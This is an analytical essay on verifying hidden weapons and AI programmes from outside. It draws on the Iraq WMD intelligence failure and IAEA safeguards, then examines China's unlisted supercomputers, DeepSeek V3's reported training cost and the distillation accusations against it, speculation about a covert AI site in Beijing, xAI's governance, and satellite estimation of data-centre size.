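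Kamel also told United Nations officials that Iraq had destroyed its forbidden weapons. This was largely true, and he had ordered the biological ones destroyed in 1991. But Iraq had destroyed them without inspectors present, so it could not easily prove that they were gone. American investigators searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, and the delivery systems chapter of their final report describes the same difficulty with missiles. Iraq admitted that it had hidden some missiles and claimed to have destroyed them by late 1991. The United Nations could not verify this and became more suspicious of Iraq's admissions. The investigators found no evidence that Iraq had kept any of the missiles.

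Kamel's defection convinced many outsiders that Iraq could hide a programme from inspectors for years. They gave less weight to his statement that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, although he had no obvious reason to protect Saddam.

### The estimate of October 2002

Inspectors left Iraq in 1998. At the end of 2000, American intelligence agencies still saw no sign of major steps towards a new nuclear programme. In October 2002, however, they stated in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They also claimed, with "high confidence", that Iraq had biological weapons.

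The nuclear judgement depended mainly on aluminium tubes. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy many thousands of them, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department, whose staff knew most about centrifuges, thought they were for 81-millimetre rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

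The number of tubes Iraq sought was also a poor fit for centrifuges. A national laboratory calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges built from these tubes to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, far more than any country secretly developing a bomb had ever run. An army could easily use that many tubes for rockets.

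The CIA's case relied on rocket specialists at an Army intelligence centre, who said the tubes were a poor choice for rockets but did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rocket. When a CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq's was copied from, the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The estimate cited the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how badly Iraq wanted them, but an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise version.

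All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and many analysts took this as evidence that Iraq meant to use them that way. They should have compared how likely a government building centrifuges was to place such an order with how likely one making rockets was. The government building centrifuges was probably less likely to place it.

The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, partly because of reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The papers behind those reports were forgeries. One dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. The American embassy in Rome received copies in October 2002, but the CIA did not examine them properly until months later. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Only the State Department's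 intelligence bureau dissented from the overall nuclear judgement.

### Curveball and the sources who seemed to confirm him

The judgement about biological weapons rested largely on Curveball, an Iraqi defector whose many reports described mobile laboratories. The foreign intelligence service that handled him would not let Americans question him and said that he spoke no English. An American official who did meet him in May 2000, to look for signs of exposure to biological agents, found that his English was excellent and that he seemed to have a hangover. The Pentagon office that distributed his reports did not try to vet him, because it thought this was the analysts' job. The analysts could judge whether the machinery he described was technically plausible, but as a chemical engineer he could have invented a plausible design.

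Three other informants had each given one report of mobile facilities, and analysts counted these as confirmation. One informant later recanted. The Pentagon had warned in May 2002 that another was a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, and it appeared in the October estimate and then in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the Security Council in February 2003. After the invasion, American forces found two trailers, and Curveball said he recognised some of their components. Investigators concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

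### How past concealment became proof

Iraq had hidden a weapons programme before 1991, and analysts were determined not to be fooled again. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. Analysts suggested that the wall across the supposed route of Curveball's trailers was temporary and that Iraq had put it up to deceive them. When satellite images showed no sign of a mobile plant that another source had described near Baghdad, they assumed that Iraq had hidden it.

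Each explanation was possible, but if analysts attributed every failure to find a weapon to concealment, no search could ever count as evidence that the weapon did not exist. They also treated Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets as evidence that they were for centrifuges. Iraq would have made that claim whether or not it was true, so it should not have changed the analysts' estimate of the odds.

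The *Case Study* accepts that analysts had reason to suspect Iraq, given its history, but blames them for letting that suspicion harden into a presumption and for not telling policymakers how thin the evidence was. The commission also found that nobody had pressed analysts to change their judgements. That is probably true of direct orders, but officials may have known without being told which conclusion would be unwelcome. The analyst who represented the Energy Department at the drafting meetings told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

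### What the inspectors said before the war

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, according to the IAEA's January report to the Security Council. They visited sites, interviewed Iraqis and examined the tubes, and the agency agreed with the Energy Department that these were probably for rockets. It recognised the Niger papers as forgeries almost as soon as the United States handed them over. On 7 March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that in three months inspectors had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme.

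Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, was more cautious than ElBaradei. His teams had found no stockpiles, but Iraq still could not account for everything it had once made. He warned the Council not to conclude that the missing weapons existed. The difference between the two men was reasonable, because a centrifuge plant on the scale suggested by the tubes would have been hard to hide from inspectors who could go almost anywhere, while a small stock of anthrax might fit in a garage. The American-led invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report.

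### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group, the American team sent to find the weapons, worked from May 2003 to September 2004. Its head, Charles Duelfer, told a Senate committee that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war (Arms Control Today, *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, 2004). The Group found that by 2002 Iraq could not have restarted nuclear work even if Saddam had ordered it. Duelfer thought American analysts had lacked "ground truth" because the United States had little contact with Iraq and few sources there (PBS NewsHour, *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD*, 2004).

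The Group was less certain about Saddam's aims. It concluded that he wanted to rebuild his weapons once the United Nations lifted its economic sanctions. But the CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), a chapter of the Group's final report, says that there was no written plan and that his lieutenants understood his intention from long acquaintance with him and his occasional remarks. Many of the lieutenants gave their evidence in prison and feared prosecution, and some blamed men who were dead or had fled. Their belief that Saddam would have restarted the programmes is decent evidence that he wanted to, but it doesn't establish that he would have done so.

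Saddam did not always know what his scientists were doing. The same report lists "the passing of misinformation through the chain of command" as a feature of his rule. David Kay, who led the Survey Group before Duelfer, said in January 2004 that scientists had brought Saddam fanciful plans for weapons, taken the money and built nothing. Kay's evidence came from interviews, and scientists in an occupied country had a reason to say they had cheated Saddam rather than served him. But his account fits the story of the painted military vehicles that would not start. If Kay was right, a spy who read Saddam's correspondence might have concluded that Iraq had more weapons projects than it did.

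Fear also helps to explain why the tubes' specifications were so exact. American analysts had thought them excessive for a rocket and had taken them as a sign of a nuclear programme. The Survey Group learned that the head of Iraq's military industries made unreasonable demands, and that his lead engineer was afraid of being blamed for rejected parts. Some engineers tightened the specifications because they had no time to find out why the rockets were inaccurate, and others because they wanted to look effective.

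In March 2005 the commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman told the president that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" (quoted by the Arms Control Association). It acknowledged that only a handful of people around Saddam had known of some of his decisions to stop weapons work, so even a well-placed spy might have missed them.

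### The Additional Protocol

The failure of the 1980s led to reforms that were in place before the false alarm. First, the IAEA began using powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples. Then its members negotiated the Additional Protocol, a model agreement completed in 1997 that a state can add to its ordinary safeguards.

A state that accepts the Protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories, research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on a nuclear site. Some of Iraq's secret work had taken place in such buildings. Inspectors may visit the declared places at 24 hours' notice. They may also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, but a state that cannot let them in may offer an alternative.

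These declarations are useful even if the state lies. If inspectors find a centrifuge factory that a government hid, they have proof that it broke its agreement, whether or not they find any uranium there. A long declaration also gives a dishonest state more chances to contradict itself. Syria told the agency that it had bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral, to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration.

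The agency still has no reliable way to find secret sites on its own. Baker concludes that it depends on tips from national intelligence services, which are voluntary and may be wrong. Iraq in 2002 shows how inspectors and intelligence services can correct each other, since inspectors could examine the tubes and the Niger papers for themselves. Inspectors are also slow. In 2021 the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement in force had undeclared activities.

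### The record of nuclear verification

Baker reviewed agreements to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements to limit American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind of agreement, the strongest widely used system of checks had no known major failure. The test ban's sensor network, for example, detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But the older safeguards against the spread of weapons failed to detect secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, though inspectors in North Korea found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

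Baker also says that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards. Iraq's crash programme is difficult to reconcile with that claim, because Iraq fully intended to divert that much material and a war stopped it.

The Additional Protocol's good record comes from very few tests, and Baker himself calls it "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. Iran is the only state he thinks may have pursued a bomb while applying the Protocol, and inspectors' samples from three undeclared sites there contained unexplained uranium particles. After a single attempt, a system that detects only half of all secret programmes would have an equally good record half the time. It is also unclear how long after the work the inspectors found the particles. States with something to hide can also decline the Protocol, and many states have not adopted it.

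The record also cannot include failures that nobody has discovered. Baker replies that most countries with a bomb want others to know about it, and that a new government often reveals the secrets of the old one. These points make a hidden arsenal unlikely, but they are less reassuring about programmes that governments started and quietly dropped.

### How far the record carries over to AI

Baker wrote the review mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, and is cautiously hopeful about AI. The review considers only agreements on training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and proposes that inspectors track those chips much as they track uranium. The IAEA's checks cost about $150 million in 2022, and a rough calculation suggests that inspecting data centres would cost no more than the nuclear inspections states already accept. States have also let inspectors get close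 to secret centrifuge designs, and even to missiles, after covering the warheads with cloth.

This optimism depends on two preparations. Engineers would have to develop chips whose past use can be verified without revealing a company's data. Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers that could be expanded. The second preparation follows from Iraq's history. The IAEA could use stronger checks soon after 1991 where it already had the authority, but the changes that needed each state's consent took years and are still incomplete.

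The failure of the old safeguards seems to be the part of the nuclear record that applies best to AI. A register of declared chips would have the same gap, because a state could keep every entry accurate while running an undeclared data centre. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state might build one underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, or make its own chips so that they never appeared in customs records. An agreement on AI would therefore need its own version of challenge inspections from the start.

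The inspectors' successes in Iraq carry over less well to AI. Uranium is rare and radioactive, and a few particles wiped up with a cloth can expose a hidden plant years later, but AI training leaves no such residue. Highly enriched uranium also has few peaceful uses, so an undeclared stock is strong evidence of a weapons programme. Inspectors who found an undeclared data centre would know that the state had broken its agreement, but they would still have to find out what it had been training there.

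## China's unlisted supercomputers and DeepSeek's training claims

No treaty obliges a government to declare its large computers. The nearest thing to a public register is the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers published every June and November since 1993. Operators enter voluntarily by sending the organisers their machine's result on Linpack, a standard test that times it on a huge set of linear equations. China first took the top place in 2010, and for years the lead passed between China, the United States and Japan, but then China's state computing centres stopped entering their largest machines.

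Accounts differ on when China stopped submitting machines to the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Express Tribune (2026) dates it to 2023, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* to about 2021, and insideHPC (2025) to 2017. The dates may differ because a country can keep entering ordinary machines while it withholds its best ones. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the ranking, has long said that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit, and that the purpose was to avoid American attention. The United States had already put several Chinese supercomputing organisations on a trade blacklist, and a new record might have brought more sanctions.

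China continued to publish its own ranking, but the ranking left out the same machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*, the hundred listed computers had a combined speed of 1.406 exaflops (one exaflops is 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second). An outsider couldn't tell from these gaps alone whether China was hiding very fast machines or had none worth entering.

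### The papers that described the missing machines

Scientists who used the new machines still wanted credit for their results. In 2019 Google announced that its Sycamore quantum processor had taken 200 seconds to do a task that would take an ordinary supercomputer 10,000 years. In *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported doing it in 304 seconds on a new Sunway supercomputer, and they described the machine to explain how. They used 107,520 processors with 390 cores each, or almost 42 million cores. Their program sustained 1.2 exaflops in single precision, which stores each number in 32 bits, and 4.4 exaflops when it stored some numbers in fewer bits.

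Readers could check whether these figures fit together. Each processor contains six groups of cores, and Liu and colleagues give the peak speed of two groups as 4.7 trillion operations a second. The peak for all the processors is therefore

3 × 4.7 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 107,520 ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup>

operations a second. The program reached 79% of this, which is high but believable for software written for one particular machine. The check would catch a careless exaggeration but not a careful one, and a team trying to outdo Google had some reason to exaggerate. But Chinese teams also entered work on this computer, which outsiders call OceanLight, for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for achievements in supercomputing, so they were inviting other specialists to examine it.

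A second machine, Tianhe-3, became known in the same way. The evidence for a third, built by Sugon, was weaker. South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500* listed it as one of three completed prototypes, but Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online* noted that nobody had entered it for the prize.

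Outsiders therefore had good reason to believe that China had at least two exascale machines (those exceeding one exaflops), but they could not rank them. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, so a single-precision result cannot be used as a Linpack score, and Dongarra confirmed that he had received no test runs from OceanLight or Tianhe-3. The circulating figures, such as the 1.3 to 1.7 exaflops and the rumoured 2.05 for Tianhe-3 that Notebookcheck repeats, were estimates.

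### What LineShine confirmed

In June 2026 LineShine, a computer at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, debuted in first place on the TOP500 ranking. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its Linpack result as 2.198 exaflops, ahead of 1.809 for the American machine El Capitan. LineShine uses Chinese-designed processors and no graphics chips.

This confirmed that China could build an exascale computer, as outsiders had believed for years, but it did not confirm any of the three older machines. Fortune (2026) counts five publicly verified exascale computers worldwide, and LineShine is the only Chinese one. A machine that ran in Shenzhen in 2026 is weak evidence about what was running elsewhere in China in 2021, so the case for OceanLight still depends mainly on the scientists' own papers.

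Much about LineShine remains unknown, including who designed its processor and which factory made it. Published core counts also differ. Tom's Hardware describes 20,480 nodes, each with two 304-core processors, for a total of about 12.5 million cores. The machine's entry in the ranking lists 13.8 million, which would require 22,680 nodes. The centre may have enlarged the machine, or one of the figures may be wrong.

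Addison Snell, who runs a firm of supercomputing analysts, told Reuters that he was not surprised by the machine's speed but was surprised by the decision to submit it to the ranking. One likely reason for submitting it is that Washington cannot cut off the suppliers of a computer built entirely from Chinese parts. An outsider who measured Chinese progress by the ranking alone would have seen almost none for years and then a sudden leap, although the biggest change was in the Chinese government's interest in publicity.

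The ranking is an even poorer guide to AI computing power. AI training mostly uses low-precision numbers, and LineShine came fourth on a test of similar work, with 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. The large cloud companies mostly don't enter their machines. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy specialist at the University of California, said that LineShine would not be among the top five if they did. A data centre's absence from the list is therefore almost no evidence that its owner is hiding it.

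### Checking DeepSeek's arithmetic

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for it when outside investors had little interest. In December 2024 it released a model called V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) stated that the final training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 chip made to comply with American export rules, and cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time, and many people concluded that a Chinese company had matched them for almost nothing.

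An outsider can test whether so few chip-hours could have been enough. V3 has 671 billion weights, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the weights work on each token, or fragment of text. For V3 the number is 37 billion. Each active weight takes part in about six operations per token during training, two to produce the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the total is

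6 × 37 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The main stage of training, called pre-training, took 2.664 million of the chip-hours. Dividing by the number of seconds in those hours gives

3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (2.664 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup>

operations a second, or about 340 trillion for each chip. The H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 990 trillion, so DeepSeek would have needed about 35% of it. This is an ordinary rate. The research organisation Epoch AI called DeepSeek's use of its chips "unspectacular" and thought the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much.

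A later paper from the same laboratory, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports that 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the original claim. The paper gives a higher speed per chip, 385 trillion operations a second, only because it counts 250 billion operations per token, where the simple formula gives 222 billion.

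*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), an outside analysis, uses its own formulas to predict that training V3 would take 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. It also applies a common rule of thumb, twenty training tokens for each weight, which suggests 13.4 trillion tokens for a model of V3's size, close to the reported 14.8 trillion.

All these checks rely on information from DeepSeek. Anyone can count V3's weights because the laboratory published them, but nobody outside can count the training tokens or read the chips' logs. DeepSeek could have used twice as many tokens and chip-hours as it reported, and the calculated speed per chip would be the same. The checks do rule out figures that plainly contradict each other, and they remove the main reason for suspicion, that the reported cost seemed impossibly low. The claim is probably true, because nothing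 about the model requires a hidden cluster to explain it.

The same figures are slightly worrying for anyone who hopes to find AI projects by their size. If each chip and its share of the cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, 2,048 chips would need about 3 megawatts, compared with 42 megawatts for LineShine. A 3-megawatt cluster could fit in an ordinary industrial building. The largest training runs of 2026 need far more power, but a government willing to stay a year or two behind could use clusters that are much harder to spot.

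### What the $5.6 million left out

The *Technical Report* stated that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also excluded salaries, and the $2 an hour was an assumed rate, since DeepSeek used its own cluster. Many readers compared this partial cost with the full budgets of American laboratories. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* suggests that DeepSeek might have liked to emphasise the figure because doing more with less is a more motivating story than owning the biggest cluster.

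The analysis firm SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had invested more than $500 million in them. TechSpot reports the firm's other estimates, about $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million for operating costs. Over a year, 50,000 chips would supply 438 million chip-hours, and V3's official training run would be 0.6% of that. High-Flyer also uses the chips for trading, so DeepSeek's portion must be smaller, but even a small portion could be enough for many experiments.

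These totals don't contradict the $5.6 million, because they measure something else. They are also less certain, because SemiAnalysis estimated the number of chips from outside the company. The cluster that DeepSeek describes in its papers on V3 may not be its only one. Zhao and colleagues write that they designed that cluster's network for up to 16,384 chips but installed only "just over two thousand" because of policy and regulatory constraints. SemiAnalysis's estimate includes 10,000 H100s, which American rules barred from China, and a laboratory that had such chips would have good reason to leave them out of its papers.

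### The accusation of copying

On 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI raised a different objection to the cost figure. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) called it misleading because it left out the cost of data taken from American models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing it to American models without permission since at least late 2024. They said the companies sent millions of requests through resellers and shared accounts that concealed who was sending them.

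In February Anthropic, the American laboratory that makes the Claude models, had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House made a similar accusation against mostly Chinese actors in an April memo. The September advisory added lists of which models each company had supposedly copied and for what purpose.

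An American company can see some of this in its own records. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the signs, such as accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. These patterns are good evidence of automated collection but weaker evidence of who was behind it, because the resellers also serve other customers. They also cannot show what the collector did with the answers. The companies that hold the records compete with the firms they accuse.

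The advisory's account of DeepSeek has a problem with dates. The agencies say the company used a dozen American models, including GPT-5, to train V3 and the reasoning model R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, eight months after V3 first appeared and seven months after R1. DeepSeek kept both names for later versions, so the agencies may have meant those. If so, much of the list is irrelevant to the $5.6 million figure, which was the cost of the December 2024 version of V3. Copying before that date could still have made the figure misleading, and the agencies do say the campaign had begun by late 2024.

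The quantity of copied data doesn't show how much it mattered. The agencies refer to billions of tokens. If DeepSeek had taken 10 billion, that would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion it used to train V3. But the last stage of V3's training, which taught the model to follow instructions and reason through problems, took only 0.2% of the chip-hours, and a small set of excellent examples may make a large difference at that stage. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that copying is the "critical core" of the companies' development, but scale alone can't support that conclusion.

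China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied the next day that the accusation had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, said American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Shepard (2026) reports in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that the six companies did not immediately answer requests for comment.

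The denial does little to change the likelihood that the accusations are true. The defence that everybody does it is more informative. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. This supports the complaint of double standards, but if the practice is that common, the Chinese companies are also more likely to have engaged in it. The ministry's comparison with American use of Chinese models doesn't address part of the accusation. Anyone can use China's open models, whereas the agencies accuse the Chinese firms of evading restrictions on closed ones.

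At least some of the six companies probably trained on the outputs of American models without permission. An outsider would need DeepSeek's training data to find out how much of V3's ability came from this.

### What tests of a released model show

V3's performance was much easier to check than its cost. DeepSeek reported a score of 59.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and published the model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could run the same questions and check the score. DeepSeek had little to gain from inventing a score that others could disprove within days. Testing a released model gives outsiders evidence of a laboratory's progress that does not depend on the laboratory's word.

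A good test score can mislead if the questions were in the training data, because the model may be repeating answers it could not have worked out. Testers have to write new questions to find out. A score can also mislead if the model was distilled, meaning that it was trained on a stronger model's outputs. Its makers might not have been able to reach that level by themselves, and they might struggle to go further if they lost access to the stronger model. The test measures what the model can do, which is what matters to someone worried about misuse, but a rival trying to forecast the laboratory's next model also needs to know how this one was trained.

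Tests cannot reveal a model that a laboratory has kept private. If two laboratories released equally good models, those models would get the same scores even if one laboratory had a much stronger model in private use. The scores are therefore only a minimum for what each laboratory could do at the time of release. Lim and Kok (2026) write in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that observers see China as slightly behind the United States. That judgement is safest read as a comparison of the models the two countries have made known.

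More money for testing would not give governments access to unreleased Chinese models. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, compare the $15 million annual budget of the American government's testing centre with almost $90 million for the British AI Security Institute. Both bodies can download an open Chinese model and study it for as long as they like, but they need the Chinese side's agreement to test one that is still inside the laboratory.

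### How far the state directs the laboratories

The usefulness of these tests depends on what the laboratories release, and the Chinese government has begun to take part in that decision. Lee and Hedlin report that the government has sent officials from its internet regulator and its main planning agency to laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, are also preparing a scheme that would sort models into green, yellow and red groups. Developers could publish green models in full, would release yellow models gradually and to vetted researchers, and would hold back red models until a review was finished.

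If China adopts such limits, its published models will become a worse guide to what its best models can do. Outsiders might notice that several laboratories had stopped releasing new models at about the same time, much as Flerov noticed the missing fission papers. They would have reason to suspect a government order but would not know whether the unreleased models were dangerous, disappointing or waiting for approval.

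The presence of officials in the laboratories is good evidence that the state wants a say in releases, but much weaker evidence that it sets the research goals, since a regulator worried about safety would also send people to talk. China's limits on foreign travel by some AI staff are similarly ambiguous, because a government might impose them on a private laboratory just to keep valuable knowledge in the country.

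The Chinese government may itself know little about the laboratories. Lee and Hedlin describe authority divided among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best-qualified experts work in private research institutes that have no power to demand access to a company's most advanced models or its internal logs. A foreign spy who read the government's files might therefore learn what officials wanted from the laboratories but get a poor account of their progress.

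American claims about the state's role vary in strength. The September advisory says that the copying took place "Likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than government direction. Fox News reports that Anthropic, when it made its own accusation, said it had no evidence of direct involvement by the Chinese government. In June 2025 Reuters quoted an anonymous American official who said that DeepSeek was aiding China's military and intelligence operations. *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025) reports that China's defence ministry called this slander. The claim is poorly supported, since it rests on one unnamed official with an interest in the matter, but the ministry's denial was predictable and is not evidence against it. Military use would not show what the laboratory's aims are, because an army can download an open model without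 its makers' help.

Chips also give the American government some influence over the laboratories. Lawfare argues that export restrictions significantly delayed V4, DeepSeek's successor to V3. If so, a late model may reflect a hardware shortage rather than secrecy or failed research.

### Beijing's military complex

China is building a military complex south-west of Beijing that outsiders call Beijing Military City. The Financial Times reported that it covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and has heavy security and signs of underground construction. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, draws on this reporting to suggest that the complex could conceal a data centre for building artificial general intelligence, though direct evidence is scarce.

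He argues that the site could hide an AI project. Its military purpose would explain the guards, it has room for an enormous data centre, and a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly hide their heat. He adds that training works best on one large campus, because chips at distant sites lose time waiting for one another. But a bombproof command centre, which Webster thinks the complex probably is, would also need space, guards and tunnels. Suppose an outsider starts with odds of 1 to 49 that the site hides an AI project. Even if the site's features were twice as likely with a hidden data centre as without one, the odds would rise only to 2 to 49, a probability of about 4%.

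Webster acknowledges that there is "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" at the site, and he presents his idea only as a possibility. He adds that a government committed to a covert programme would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but the analysts in 2002 reasoned the same way when satellite images showed no sign of an Iraqi mobile weapons plant.

Analysts already use satellite images to measure data centres by their cooling equipment and electrical connections. New high-voltage lines with far more capacity than a headquarters needs, a lake that stayed unusually warm in winter, or records of large chip deliveries to the site would each be much more likely if there were a hidden data centre there than if there were not. The United States and China have begun official talks on AI, but so far these concern a channel for reporting incidents, which would not let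 either country inspect such a site.

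## xAI, a laboratory directed by one owner

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. It makes Grok, a chatbot that also answers questions on X, his social network. Musk tends to announce xAI's data centres early and in round numbers, so outsiders can find out where it trains its models and compare his claims with pictures of the sites, but it is harder for them to find out what he wants Grok to do.

### Who could overrule Musk

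xAI bought X in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller each time. The laboratory, now often called SpaceXAI, thus became part of a company that was about to sell shares to the public and had to publish a prospectus.

According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten, and the Class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves. Someone who owned all the Class B shares could cast half the votes with only about 9% of the company. Musk had 85.1% of the votes before the IPO, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* put his voting power afterwards at about 82.4%. Fortune (2026) reports that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive,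 chairman or director. Investors who objected to this wrote that "as a mathematical matter" he could lose these posts only if he voted for his own removal.

Courts and regulators can still overrule Musk, and so can a committee of directors when he has a conflict of interest. In October 2026 he said that SpaceX and his car company, Tesla, had set up special committees to consider a merger, and that he could not take part in their discussions, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026). Those committees are considering only the merger and have no authority over what Grok's developers build.

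The move into SpaceX made the laboratory's finances public. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that the AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) reports that in August the company disclosed setting aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs. Some of the disputes are over sexualised fake images from Grok. The company reported all these figures itself, but investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so the figures deserve more trust than a post on X. They cover the laboratory's spending and don't show what Musk has told its researchers to build.

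### Measuring a data centre from outside

Epoch AI estimates the size of large AI data centres, mainly from satellite images. According to its *Methodology*, analysts start with news reports, company announcements, permits and social media, which usually narrow a site down to a town or county. They then look there for a large building with cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which connects it to the electricity grid. A warehouse may be just as big but doesn't need all three. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts found freshly cleared land in images of the county and recognised the buildings on it from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

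The next step is to count the cooling units and their fans, which are visible in images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Since the chips turn their electricity into heat, the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can use. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit removes, given its type, its size and its fans. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, every fan 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. They could check this against a permit, which gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry convention, every 3 gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts, so the permitted capacity was

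144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 megawatts

The match is impressive, but Epoch AI has adjusted its model to fit reference cases, so the model may be less accurate on a new site.

Cooling equipment also removes heat from lights and power supplies, so the analysts divide the total by an overhead factor to get "IT power", the power available to the computing equipment alone. To get the power of the whole facility, they multiply IT power by about 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

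The last step is to estimate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. Images can't show which chips are inside, so unless the company has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from estimates of the owner's recent purchases. It then converts the result to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. For example, according to SpaceX's prospectus, the first cluster at Colossus 2, xAI's newer data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 110,000 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the servers. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 239 megawatts of IT power. Each processor is about as fast as two and a half H100s, so the cluster is equivalent to about 278,000 H100s.

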